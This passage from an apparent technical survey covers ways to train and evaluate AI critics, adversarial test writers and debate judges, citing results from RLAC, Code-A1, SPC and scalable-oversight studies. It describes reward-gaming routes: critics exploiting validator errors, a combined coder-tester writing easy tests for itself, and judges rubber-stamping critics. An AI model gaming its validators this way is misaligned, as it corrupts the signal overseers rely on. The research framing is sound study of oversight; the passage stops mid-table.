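If $s$ is 0.5, the generator should switch only when $p$ is below about 0.26. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, it should switch whenever $p$ is below 0.33.

The weights would encourage wrong first answers if they also applied to the first answer, because correcting a mistake gets more weight than being right from the start. Xu and colleagues avoid this by training mainly the second answer, and first-answer accuracy stayed close to its original level.

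Average accuracy after the stock criticism, across three sets of chemistry, biology and earth science questions, rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Rewarding only the final answer left the larger model at 45.03%. That reward is the same whether the generator kept a right answer or fixed a wrong one.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the full system corrected answers on 13.54% of questions, up from 2.78% before training, but it also spoiled more answers, 4.58% compared with 2.68%. The increase in spoiled answers came from a final step in which a separate model reads the candidate answers and chooses one. Before that step, training had reduced spoiled answers to 1.68% and raised corrections to 8.11%, for an accuracy of 53.00%. A builder who especially wants to protect right answers might therefore leave out the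 final step.

Because the criticism contained nothing specific, these gains show that training can improve how a model rechecks its work, not that a critic's comments are useful. Since the method uses extra model calls, it also needs to be compared with voting over several first answers.

### Critique practice in a generator's own training

Practice in criticising other models' answers can also help train a generator that will later work alone. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang et al., 2025) used ordinary RLVR to train Qwen3-4B to write programs, but replaced some of the programming exercises with critique exercises. In these, the model read a problem and another model's program, reasoned about the program, and judged whether it was correct. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched a label based on tests and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the written critique.

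| Share of training spent on critique practice | Average score on coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8% |
| 0% (ordinary RLVR) | 45.7% |
| 20% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 46.2% |
| 100% | 44.5% |

Replacing a fifth of the exercises with critique practice improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 1.5 points, with the same total amount of training data. Critique practice alone did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning and no better than leaving the model untrained. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to judge programs drifts away from writing them. The 20% mixture also helped a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 51.5% with the mixture and 49.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On four logic tasks outside programming, the smaller model scored 52.8% with the mixture and 48.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

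The coding average may overstate the gains because Ruan and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its score on LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks in that average. Without LiveCodeBench, the smaller model's gain over ordinary RLVR falls from 1.5 points to about 1.2.

Critique practice did not make the model a useful critic of its own finished work. Ruan and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs for each problem and critique each program 64 times. Choosing the program with the most favourable verdicts did not improve the model's score. However, the model did write longer reasoning before answering, so the benefit of critique practice seems to come from more careful work on the first answer.

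## Training against an adversarial critic whose objections can be checked

A critic rewarded for successful revisions can end up solving the task itself. An adversarial critic has no incentive to do this. If a validator checks each objection before either model is rewarded, the critic also has no incentive to invent faults.

In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to write biographies and computer programs. The method suits tasks in which an answer must meet so many requirements that checking them all would be slow or impossible.

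### Scoring an answer by its worst fault

An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate facts, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. Let $C$ be the full list of requirements for a task. For an answer $a$ and a requirement $c$, the validator's ruling $R(a,c)$ is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so its score is the product of all the rulings. A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if the smallest of them is 1, and therefore

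$$\prod_{c \in C} R(a,c) = \min_{c \in C} R(a,c)$$

Finding the minimum still seems to require the whole list. But a single violated requirement is enough to show that the minimum is 0, so a critic that can find one makes the rest of the list unnecessary. Training becomes a contest over one number:

$$\max_{\text{generator}} \; \min_{\text{critic}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(a,c)\right]$$

The generator chooses the answer $a$, and the critic reads it and chooses the requirement $c$.

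Suppose a biography has 30 facts, one of them false. A perfect critic picks the false one, and a single check gives the biography its correct score of 0. A critic that picks at random finds the false one 1 time in 30, so the expected reward is 0.97, the share of facts that are true. Real critics fall between these two. As the critic improves, the generator's reward depends less on how many facts are true and more on whether all of them are.

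The contest is equivalent to checking the full list only if the critic finds a violated requirement whenever one exists and the validator judges it correctly. The table shows what the models learn when either condition fails.

| Failure | Who gets the reward | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The critic misses a real fault | Generator | The generator keeps making the kinds of mistake this critic overlooks |
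| The validator accepts a false claim that the critic challenged | Generator | The generator repeats such claims, and the critic stops challenging them |
| The validator rejects a true claim | Critic | The generator leaves out such claims, and the critic targets them |

An adversarial critic makes the last failure more serious, because it searches for any objection that wins, including those that win by mistake. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 2% of true facts, independently of one another. A flawless biography with 30 facts then has a 45% chance of containing at least one that the validator would reject:

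$$1-(1-0.02)^{30} = 0.45$$

A critic that learned to recognise such facts could win against nearly half of all flawless biographies. So an error rate that would hardly affect an average over all 30 facts can distort a score based on the worst fact.

### One training round on a biography

In one example from Wu and colleagues, the generator writes about Amina Wadud, a scholar of Islam. Its sixth sentence describes her as the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. A training round then goes as follows:

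1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each biography with its sentences numbered and names one doubtful fact. It gives a reason, the number of the sentence, and the suspect claim in at most eight words. It does this four times per biography.
3. The validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence. Without this step, the critic could win by attributing a false claim to the generator.
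4. The validator compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator scores 1 and the critic 0.
5. DPO updates both models.

The generator is updated on pairs of biographies of the same person, where the preferred one survived its checks and the rejected one failed. The critic is updated on pairs of objections to the same biography, where the validator upheld the preferred one and dismissed the other.

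Before training, the critic objected to the general description of Wadud as a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked the sixth sentence and explained that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York, not in a mosque. The validator judges only the claim, so a persuasive explanation doesn't help the critic.

With 120 people in the training set, a round takes 4,800 checks. Checking about 30 facts in each of the 1,200 biographies would take 36,000.

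### Results on biographies

FactScore, the main measure, is the share of a text's facts that Wikipedia supports. The next table gives averages for eight-sentence biographies that Qwen3-8B wrote about 50 people who were not in the training set. The reward model in the second row scores a whole text without looking anything up.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks in training |
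|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than checking every fact, with 5.7 times fewer checks. It also scored slightly higher on four-sentence biographies and with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Over three training runs with the smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and checking every fact averaged 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.016. On questions about medical conditions, the scores were closer (0.955 for RLAC and 0.945 for checking every fact), but RLAC needed 6.8 times fewer checks.

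Fewer checks gave a better result, possibly in part because splitting a text into facts produces overlapping claims. From one sentence about the performer Aaron Kwok, the procedure may extract that he is a singer, a Hong Kong singer and a renowned Hong Kong singer, so a single statement counts several times in the reward.

The saving applies only to the validator. RLAC also has to train the critic and run it thousands of times per round, so it saves money overall only when checks are expensive. Because FactScore provided both the training rulings and the final scores, the results can't show whether the generator learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

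The critic also needs time to become useful. In the first rounds, many of its objections were minor or mistaken, and the generator's FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. Anyone who stopped after a short trial could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

### Does the critic need to keep learning?

To find out which parts of RLAC matter, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed critic and, separately, with a validator that returned random results.

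| Training setup | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random rulings | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Fixed critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the generator | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

Random rulings left the generator slightly worse than no training at all, so the contest is useless without a validator that tracks the truth.

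The fixed critic produced the higher FactScore, partly because the generator wrote less. It gave fewer correct facts than before training, while the generator with a co-trained critic gave more. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the fixed critic's score as superficial. That criticism is fair if readers want informative biographies. But compared with the fixed critic, the co-trained critic led to 3.81 more correct facts and 1.07 more incorrect ones, so only 78% of the additional facts were correct. Readers who care mainly about avoiding errors might prefer the fixed critic.

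Scoring an answer by its worst fault encourages short answers. If each fact is independently right 90% of the time, a biography with 10 facts is flawless 35% of the time, and one with 20 facts only 12% of the time. Requiring a set number of sentences limits this, but the generator can still fill them with vague praise. Developers should therefore also specify what an answer must contain, and report both the number and the percentage of facts that are correct.

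The fixed critic also became easier to avoid. Late in training, about 81% of the facts it challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic. In programming, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The fixed critic's tests had become small variations on earlier ones.

The effect on the programs themselves was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the generator's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the co-trained one, a difference of two problems between the critics.

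### Programs, where nobody can list every test

Checking every fact in a biography is laborious but possible, whereas no finite list of tests covers every input to most programs. A critic is therefore more useful for these programs, where it can search for an input that causes a failure.

RLAC's critic writes a test input but not the expected output. The validator runs a reference solution and the generator's program on that input, and the critic wins if their outputs differ. This prevents the critic from winning by giving a wrong expected output. The training problems came without reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write solutions and kept those that passed the existing tests.

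In one problem, the generator had to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills the new area with empty pixels. Its program returned a blank canvas of the right size, erasing the drawing. The untrained critic tested the program on an empty canvas, which has no drawing to erase. The trained critic used a two-by-two canvas of filled pixels, which exposes the fault. But the instructions don't explicitly require the old drawing to be kept. Correctness is judged against the reference solution, so if that also returned a blank canvas, the critic would lose despite raising a sensible objection.

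RLAC used 2,000 training problems, 9% of the roughly 22,000 available to the methods it was compared with. The table shows average scores over nine benchmark results.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed set of tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC's gains over a fixed set of tests are under one point, and it did not lead on every benchmark, but it reached this level with far less training data. It also ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, though tests take little compute to run. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead, the second model's average was almost the same, at 56.5, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the validator and generator belonging to the same family.

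### Training a test writer against a programmer

Several other projects use a test writer as the critic, and much of their work concerns how to reward it. A test writer rewarded whenever correct programs pass its tests learns to write trivial ones, as *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. If it is rewarded only for tests that are hard to pass, it may produce difficult tests by chance without learning to predict the right answers.

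Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, combine the two aims. Their test writer reads a program and writes five tests, each with an input and a predicted output, which the validator checks against a known correct solution. If the prediction is wrong, the validator substitutes the right output and keeps the test, but the test doesn't count as valid. The test writer's reward is

$$R_T = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)D$$

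where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid and $D$ measures how hard they are for the program. With $\alpha = 0$, training was unstable, and a combined measure of the tests' accuracy and power to detect bugs fell from 7.14 to 3.94. With $\alpha = 1$, the tests became trivial. Wang and colleagues used 0.5.

*Code-A1* also trained separate models to write the programs and the tests. A single model that does both can benefit from writing easy tests for itself, since it regains as a programmer the reward it loses as a test writer. Developers usually prevent this by hiding the program from the test writer, but that makes the tests less specific. In *Code-A1*, hiding the program lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter programmer's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, from 72.7% to 68.7%.

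The programmer may also learn to fix whatever the critic is currently attacking and forget what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues keep a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed. The programmer's reward depends equally on old and new tests, and a test leaves the store once the programmer passes it. Without the store, the HumanEval+ score fell to 69.7%.

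The full method beat training on human-written tests by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the smallest model's gain came from better tests rather than from a critic that adapts during training. When Wang and colleagues trained a new programmer on a fixed set of tests from the finished test writer, it averaged 56.75%, compared with 56.95% for the full contest and 56.23% for human tests. A builder could therefore train a test writer once and reuse its tests, at least with a small programmer. RLAC's fixed critic did worse in comparison, but it had not been trained as a critic.

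The test writer may be more valuable than the code generator it is trained against. In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) rewarded a test writer for exposing faults in a code generator's solutions. They report that a Qwen3-4B model trained this way wrote better unit tests than GPT-4.1, a much stronger model in general.

These methods need fewer human-written tests, but most still need correct programs. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes this point about Lee, Hwang and Lee's method, which uses reference programs during training. *ACE* (2026) uses only how programs behave when they run, without expected outputs. It discards any test that makes every candidate program fail, because such tests usually have invalid inputs. That rule would also discard a valid test that exposes a fault all the candidates share.

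### Critics trained on planted errors

A developer can also have one model plant errors for the critic to find. Contractors did this by hand for CriticGPT by inserting bugs. A model can do it continuously and make the errors harder to find as the critic improves, provided there is a way to confirm that the errors are real.

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic and a "sneaky generator" against each other on mathematical reasoning. The generator rewrites a correct solution step as a subtly wrong one. No answer key exists for individual steps, so a solver model completes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The critic then judges whether the step is correct. If it misses the error,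 the generator gets +1 and the critic gets −1. If it catches the error, the rewards are reversed.

Correct steps are mixed in, so the critic can't win by rejecting everything. The solver's part in the reward also matters. When the sneaky generator was trained without counting its failed attempts to mislead the solver, the share of its steps that misled the solver fell from 21.5% to 12.1%.

Both models started as Qwen2.5-7B. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled solution steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% after imitation training to 76.8% after one round of adversarial training and 77.7% after two. The second round helped only when the opponents were more evenly matched. The updated sneaky generator fooled the updated critic 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%. It fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games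 produced the 77.7% accuracy.

Average accuracy can hide an increase in false alarms. On PRM800K, another set of labelled steps, the first round raised the share of errors caught from 74.2% to 86.1%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on correct steps from 32.2% to 40.6%. After the second round, the critic caught 76.9% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 25.2%. Most of the final improvement on this benchmark therefore came from fewer false alarms.

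Chen and colleagues also used the critic to check a solver's work step by step, with up to five attempts at any step it rejected. Combined with a vote over five solutions, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on MATH500 from 82.0% to 85.2%, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 23.3%. The vote without a critic used less compute, so it is unclear whether adding the critic helps more than using the same compute for more votes. The experiments covered only mathematics.

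#### Real errors that are not realistic

A validator can confirm that a planted error is real without showing that anyone would make it. The solver check in *SPC*, for instance, discards every error that the solver recovers from.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, measured this problem in programming. They trained one model both to plant bugs in correct programs and to repair them. They rewarded a planted bug if it let the program run, made it fail at least one test, and was neither too easy nor impossible for the model to repair in four attempts. Repairs improved at first, but later got worse on bugs that people had written or edited, apparently because the planted bugs had become less like ordinary mistakes.

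The remedy was a reference set of 900 realistic bugs. The model earned an extra reward for planting bugs that resembled them, and it also practised repairing the reference bugs. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% with ordinary self-play and 36.1% with both uses of the reference set. With only one of the two uses, it was 29.5% or 30.9%, depending on which was kept. Most of the gain was on bugs that language models, including the original version of this one, had made while trying to write correct programs. On human-written bugs, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, though a reference set of only human-written bugs raised it to 67.5%. It is therefore worthwhile for builders to collect examples of the errors they expect in use, and even 50 were enough to help.

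Other work has run into the same difficulty. *ATGen* (2025) warns that asking a model directly for faulty code can teach a test writer to detect artificial flaws. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model told simply to insert bugs made superficial one-line changes, which taught the repairer little. *SWE-growth* (2026), which plants bugs in whole code repositories, first trains its bug writer on examples built from real issues that developers have resolved.

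Developers also use self-play in safety training. An attacker model looks for prompts that draw out harmful replies, and a defender model learns to resist them.

### Limits of the method

#### Faults the critic never raises

When one kind of objection wins, training makes the critic raise it more often. The generator learns to avoid that fault but isn't penalized for other faults until the critic finds them. Continued training helps only if the critic still tries different objections often enough to find others that win.

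The instructions can further narrow what the critic looks for. RLAC's critic has to name the "most clearly verifiable factual error", so it is more likely to pick a wrong date or place than a misleading account of someone's importance. Developers can sort the critic's objections by type after each round to see whether it is raising fewer kinds. A separate test set should include faults that the critic seldom mentions, because the training reward can't measure them.

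#### Validators that make mistakes

Wu and colleagues argue that a critic that keeps adapting makes training robust to an imperfect validator. Their evidence is encouraging but limited. The reference solutions for programs passed 99.7% of the existing tests, which suggests that the validator's rulings were seldom wrong, although those tests also contained errors. Training failed when they made the rulings completely random. They did not test validators that are wrong 5% or 20% of the time, the range many builders will face.

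The validator's error rate on the objections it upholds is more informative here than its average error rate. A builder can have people review a sample of upheld objections in each round. If the share that was wrongly upheld rises, the critic is probably learning to exploit the validator.

#### Tasks without a validator

Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing. Some details in this work can be checked, such as whether a cited paper exists or a character's age stays consistent, but no test or lookup can decide whether an ending is satisfying. If the critic raises only checkable objections, the generator gets no reward for improving anything else, and the prose may get worse without affecting the score. Allowing other objections requires a judge to rule on them, as in Kim and colleagues' work on creative writing, and the critic can then win by persuading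 the judge.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to make a judge's standards harder to exploit. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. An attacker then writes answers that satisfy the rubric but do the task badly. After a separate step confirms the defects, the system revises the rubric so that the bad answers score lower, and the attacker tries again. This can close loopholes before a generator finds them. But because the whole process is automated, models also decide what counts as a defect, and any weakness that both the attacker and the confirmation step miss stays in the rubric.

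## Testing whether the judge can make use of a critic

When no validator can settle an objection, a judge has to rule on it. Before training anything, a builder can run a small test of whether a critic makes those rulings more accurate. The generator answers a few hundred questions whose correct answers the builder knows. The judge rules on each answer twice, once without a critique and once with one, and the builder checks which set of rulings is more accurate.

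### What the judge sees without a critic

Without a critic, the judge can read the generator's answer alone or also read the generator's defence of it. The second arrangement is called consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a comparison for judged debate. In many versions, the judge can question the model defending the answer, called the consultant.

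Many experiments assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time that answer is wrong. Judges do worse in this setup than in debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human judges, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But a generator in a real loop normally defends an answer it chose itself. Open consultancy lets the consultant choose its answer, so it is a fairer comparison for most builders.

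A builder should test the judge with the answer alone as well as with open consultancy, where the judge also sees a one-sided defence of the answer. That defence can mislead the judge, and a critic may then seem useful only because it undoes the harm.

### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose the generator gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Alone, the judge accepts 55 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. With a critic, it accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy rises from 70% to 82%.

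Accuracy can flatter a judge that hardly ever rejects anything. If it accepted all 100 answers, it would still be 60% accurate. Macro-F1 avoids this by scoring the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaging the two scores. For each kind of answer,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct verdicts of that kind}}{\text{all verdicts of that kind} + \text{all answers of that kind}}$$

Alone, the judge accepts 80 answers, 55 of them correctly, so its score on right answers is 110/(80 + 60), or 0.79. It rejects 20 answers, 15 of them correctly, so its score on wrong answers is 30/(20 + 40), or 0.50. The average is 0.64.

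| Judge | Accuracy | F1 on right answers | F1 on wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| With a critic | 82% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Accepts everything | 60% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

Macro-F1 is also biased, because a critic could raise it slightly just by making the judge accept fewer answers. On these 100 answers, a judge that accepts half at random would score about 0.49, while one that accepts 90% at random would score about 0.44.

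Youden's J is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is a useful second measure because it is zero for any judge that guesses. In the example, J rises from 0.29 to 0.60. If the generator receives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, J is also how much higher the average reward is for right answers than for wrong ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes a similar comparison central to its benchmark, which measures how far a supervision method favours telling the truth over deception.

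### Results for five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues ran this kind of test in May 2026 on 976 programming contest problems and the 120 logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. They labeled the programs using hidden tests and the puzzle answers by checking for an exact match with the correct grid.

In each pairing, one model served as both generator and critic, and a weaker model served as judge. The generator wrote an answer, and the critic decided whether to agree with it. Both then made speeches in two rounds, without seeing each other's speech from the same round. The judge could see the task, the answer and all the speeches. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, only the generator spoke.

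| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

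The critic helped in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The intervals for those two still include gains of about three points.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three successful pairings, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. These points appear to be percentages of all verdicts, not just verdicts on wrong answers. Accuracy figures in *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), a later account of the same project, imply that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing rejected about 28 more of every 100 wrong answers. Opus 4.5, by contrast, rejected too many right answers when it worked alone. After it read the critic's first comment, its acceptance rate rose by 33 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

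#### How much the judge's prompt matters

About half of the larger Qwen pairing's gain depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and to work through an example itself before giving a verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while its score with a critic barely changed, so the critic's benefit shrank to 7.3 points.

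The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, scored lower with the shorter prompt in every condition, partly because it gave more verdicts in an unreadable format. A builder should therefore find a good prompt for each judge working alone before measuring what a critic adds.

#### One critique was enough

The later speeches did not measurably improve the verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of answers whether it saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. A single critique is therefore a sensible starting point for scoring answers. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models, so longer exchanges could still be useful in training.

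Extra text from the generator's side did not help the judge as much as a critic did. When two consultants each defended their own answer, macro-F1 on code rose by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen judge, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

Using a stronger judge is a more serious alternative. Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that already served as critic. When the judge read only the answer, this raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801. When the judges also read the critic's opening, both scored about 0.85. The larger model judging alone therefore achieved most of the improvement that the critic gave the smaller judge. A builder who is able to run a critic on every answer should also test that model as the judge.

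### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings and failed in the others.

First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic either agrees or disagrees with each answer, so a builder can calculate its macro-F1 and compare it with that of the judge reading the answer alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the successful pairings, the critic scored well above the judge, and the judge's score after reading the critic's comments was within three points of the critic's.

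A large generation-verification gap, where a model checks answers much better than it produces them, did not predict success. In all five pairings, the stronger model checked answers more accurately than it solved the problems, but this does not show whether the judge can already check answers as well as the stronger model.

The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims, for example by working through the median function on [1, 2, 3, 4], instead of summarising them. A judge that summarises them will note that the critic found a fault and the generator disagrees, then decide which sounds more credible.

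Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict to measure how often it had worked through the problem on its own.

| Pairing | Consultancy | Debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
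| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two unsuccessful judges checked less themselves after a critic had commented, so it is worth reading a sample of the judge's explanations as well as counting its correct verdicts.

#### Checking or copying?

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it appears in the table. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If a critic is no more accurate than the judge, the judge may gain little even by checking carefully.

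The successful judges may also have relied on the critic more than their explanations imply. *When does debate help a weak judge* suggests that much of their behaviour was "likely just rubber stamping". In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of that drop, since a critic makes more mistakes on them. But a judge that copied an accurate critic would also do well on the main test.

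A judge that copies the critic is redundant, but does no harm while the critic is accurate. Copying becomes dangerous if training later rewards the critic for winning arguments. In these experiments it was not rewarded for winning, and it could agree with the generator. In an online discussion of the work, one commenter called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Anyone who plans to train an adversarial critic should therefore add a harder test, in which another model writes persuasive false objections to correct answers. The share of those answers that the judge still accepts is a better guide to how it will handle an adversarial critic.

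#### What five pairings can establish

With three successes and two failures, a measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successful pairings highest one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered other explanations, including the judge's general ability and the generation-verification gap, and considering several makes it more likely that one would match by chance. They describe their first condition as a hypothesis that fits these pairings rather than an established law. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so some broader ability could explain the results.

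Another reason for doubt is that every critic came from the same family as its judge. Related models may be unusually good at interpreting each other's arguments, but they may also miss the same errors.

The later account adds three pairings on mathematics, and the critic helped in two of them. One was gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code, so a builder needs to test each combination of models and task. The gpt-oss gain also depends on the comparison, because its judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 from reading the answer alone. The generator's defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was without that defence.

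### Checking the labels first

Faulty labels can reverse the result of the test. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the judge apparently accepted 90% of wrong programs under debate, compared with 30% when it read only the program. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. Their automated check of all 1,140 tasks found at least one problem in 646.

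The instructions for one task, for example, specified a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the benchmark counted the verdict as a mistake.

Answer keys for mathematics can also mislead when a generator reaches the right number through a false step. If the critic objects to that step, the objection is scored as a false alarm. Annotated solutions avoid this problem. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides data sets with the errors marked.

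### Why hidden information makes critics look useful

Earlier experiments often gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, mainly used questions about long stories. Two models argued for different answers and could quote the story, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Debate led both human and AI judges to the right answer more often than consultancy did.

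A judge in this position is close to guessing at first, because the answer depends on a story it has not read. Any relevant quotation gives it new evidence, and it needs little skill to use a passage that settles the question. The result shows that opposing debaters can quote such passages, which is valuable when a judge can't read everything. It is weaker evidence that a critic can help a judge that has seen all the material but can't follow the reasoning.

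In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and science, with four judge models of different strengths. Debate beat consultancy on every set when the researchers assigned the consultant its answer. How the results compared with those of a judge answering alone depended on what the judge could see.

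Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, though a judge that could read the article did better still. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had a small advantage or none, even with judges that were weaker than the debaters but reasonably capable. This may be because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates.

The 2024 study also let models choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was just as likely to believe the consultant when its answer was wrong as when it was right. In the matching version of debate, where an opponent always argued the other side, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept right answers but much less likely to accept wrong ones. So an opponent can make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones even when the judge's average accuracy hardly changes.

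Elasky and colleagues found gains when nothing was hidden from the judge, so their results are more relevant to most critique loops than the gains on hidden stories. The comparison with the 2024 study isn't exact, because the tasks and models differed and the critic could agree with the generator.

This freedom matters because a real generator may produce several answers that are all wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier tested debates between two GPT-5 generators on a corrected version of BigCodeBench. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Hearing two confident sides apparently led it to assume that one must be right. Builders should include cases where every answer is wrong in the test and let the judge reject them all. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan,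 Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines the limits of debate without such restrictions on its form.

### Judges that already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues chose questions on which their human judges began with no strong view. In ordinary use, judges often begin with a strong view, which can determine whether a critic has any effect.

Suppose the evidence in a debate is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A judge that begins with even odds should then give the claim an 80% chance of being true. A judge that begins by giving it only a 10% chance should move to about 31%:

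$$\frac{0.10 \times 4}{0.10 \times 4 + 0.90} = 0.31$$

The debate moves the second judge closer to the correct answer, but its verdict is still wrong. A judge that began with 90% confidence in the correct answer would have been right without the debate. The same argument therefore improves only the first judge's accuracy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied such opinions in October 2026 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The AI judges in the following table had no belief added to their instructions.

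| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
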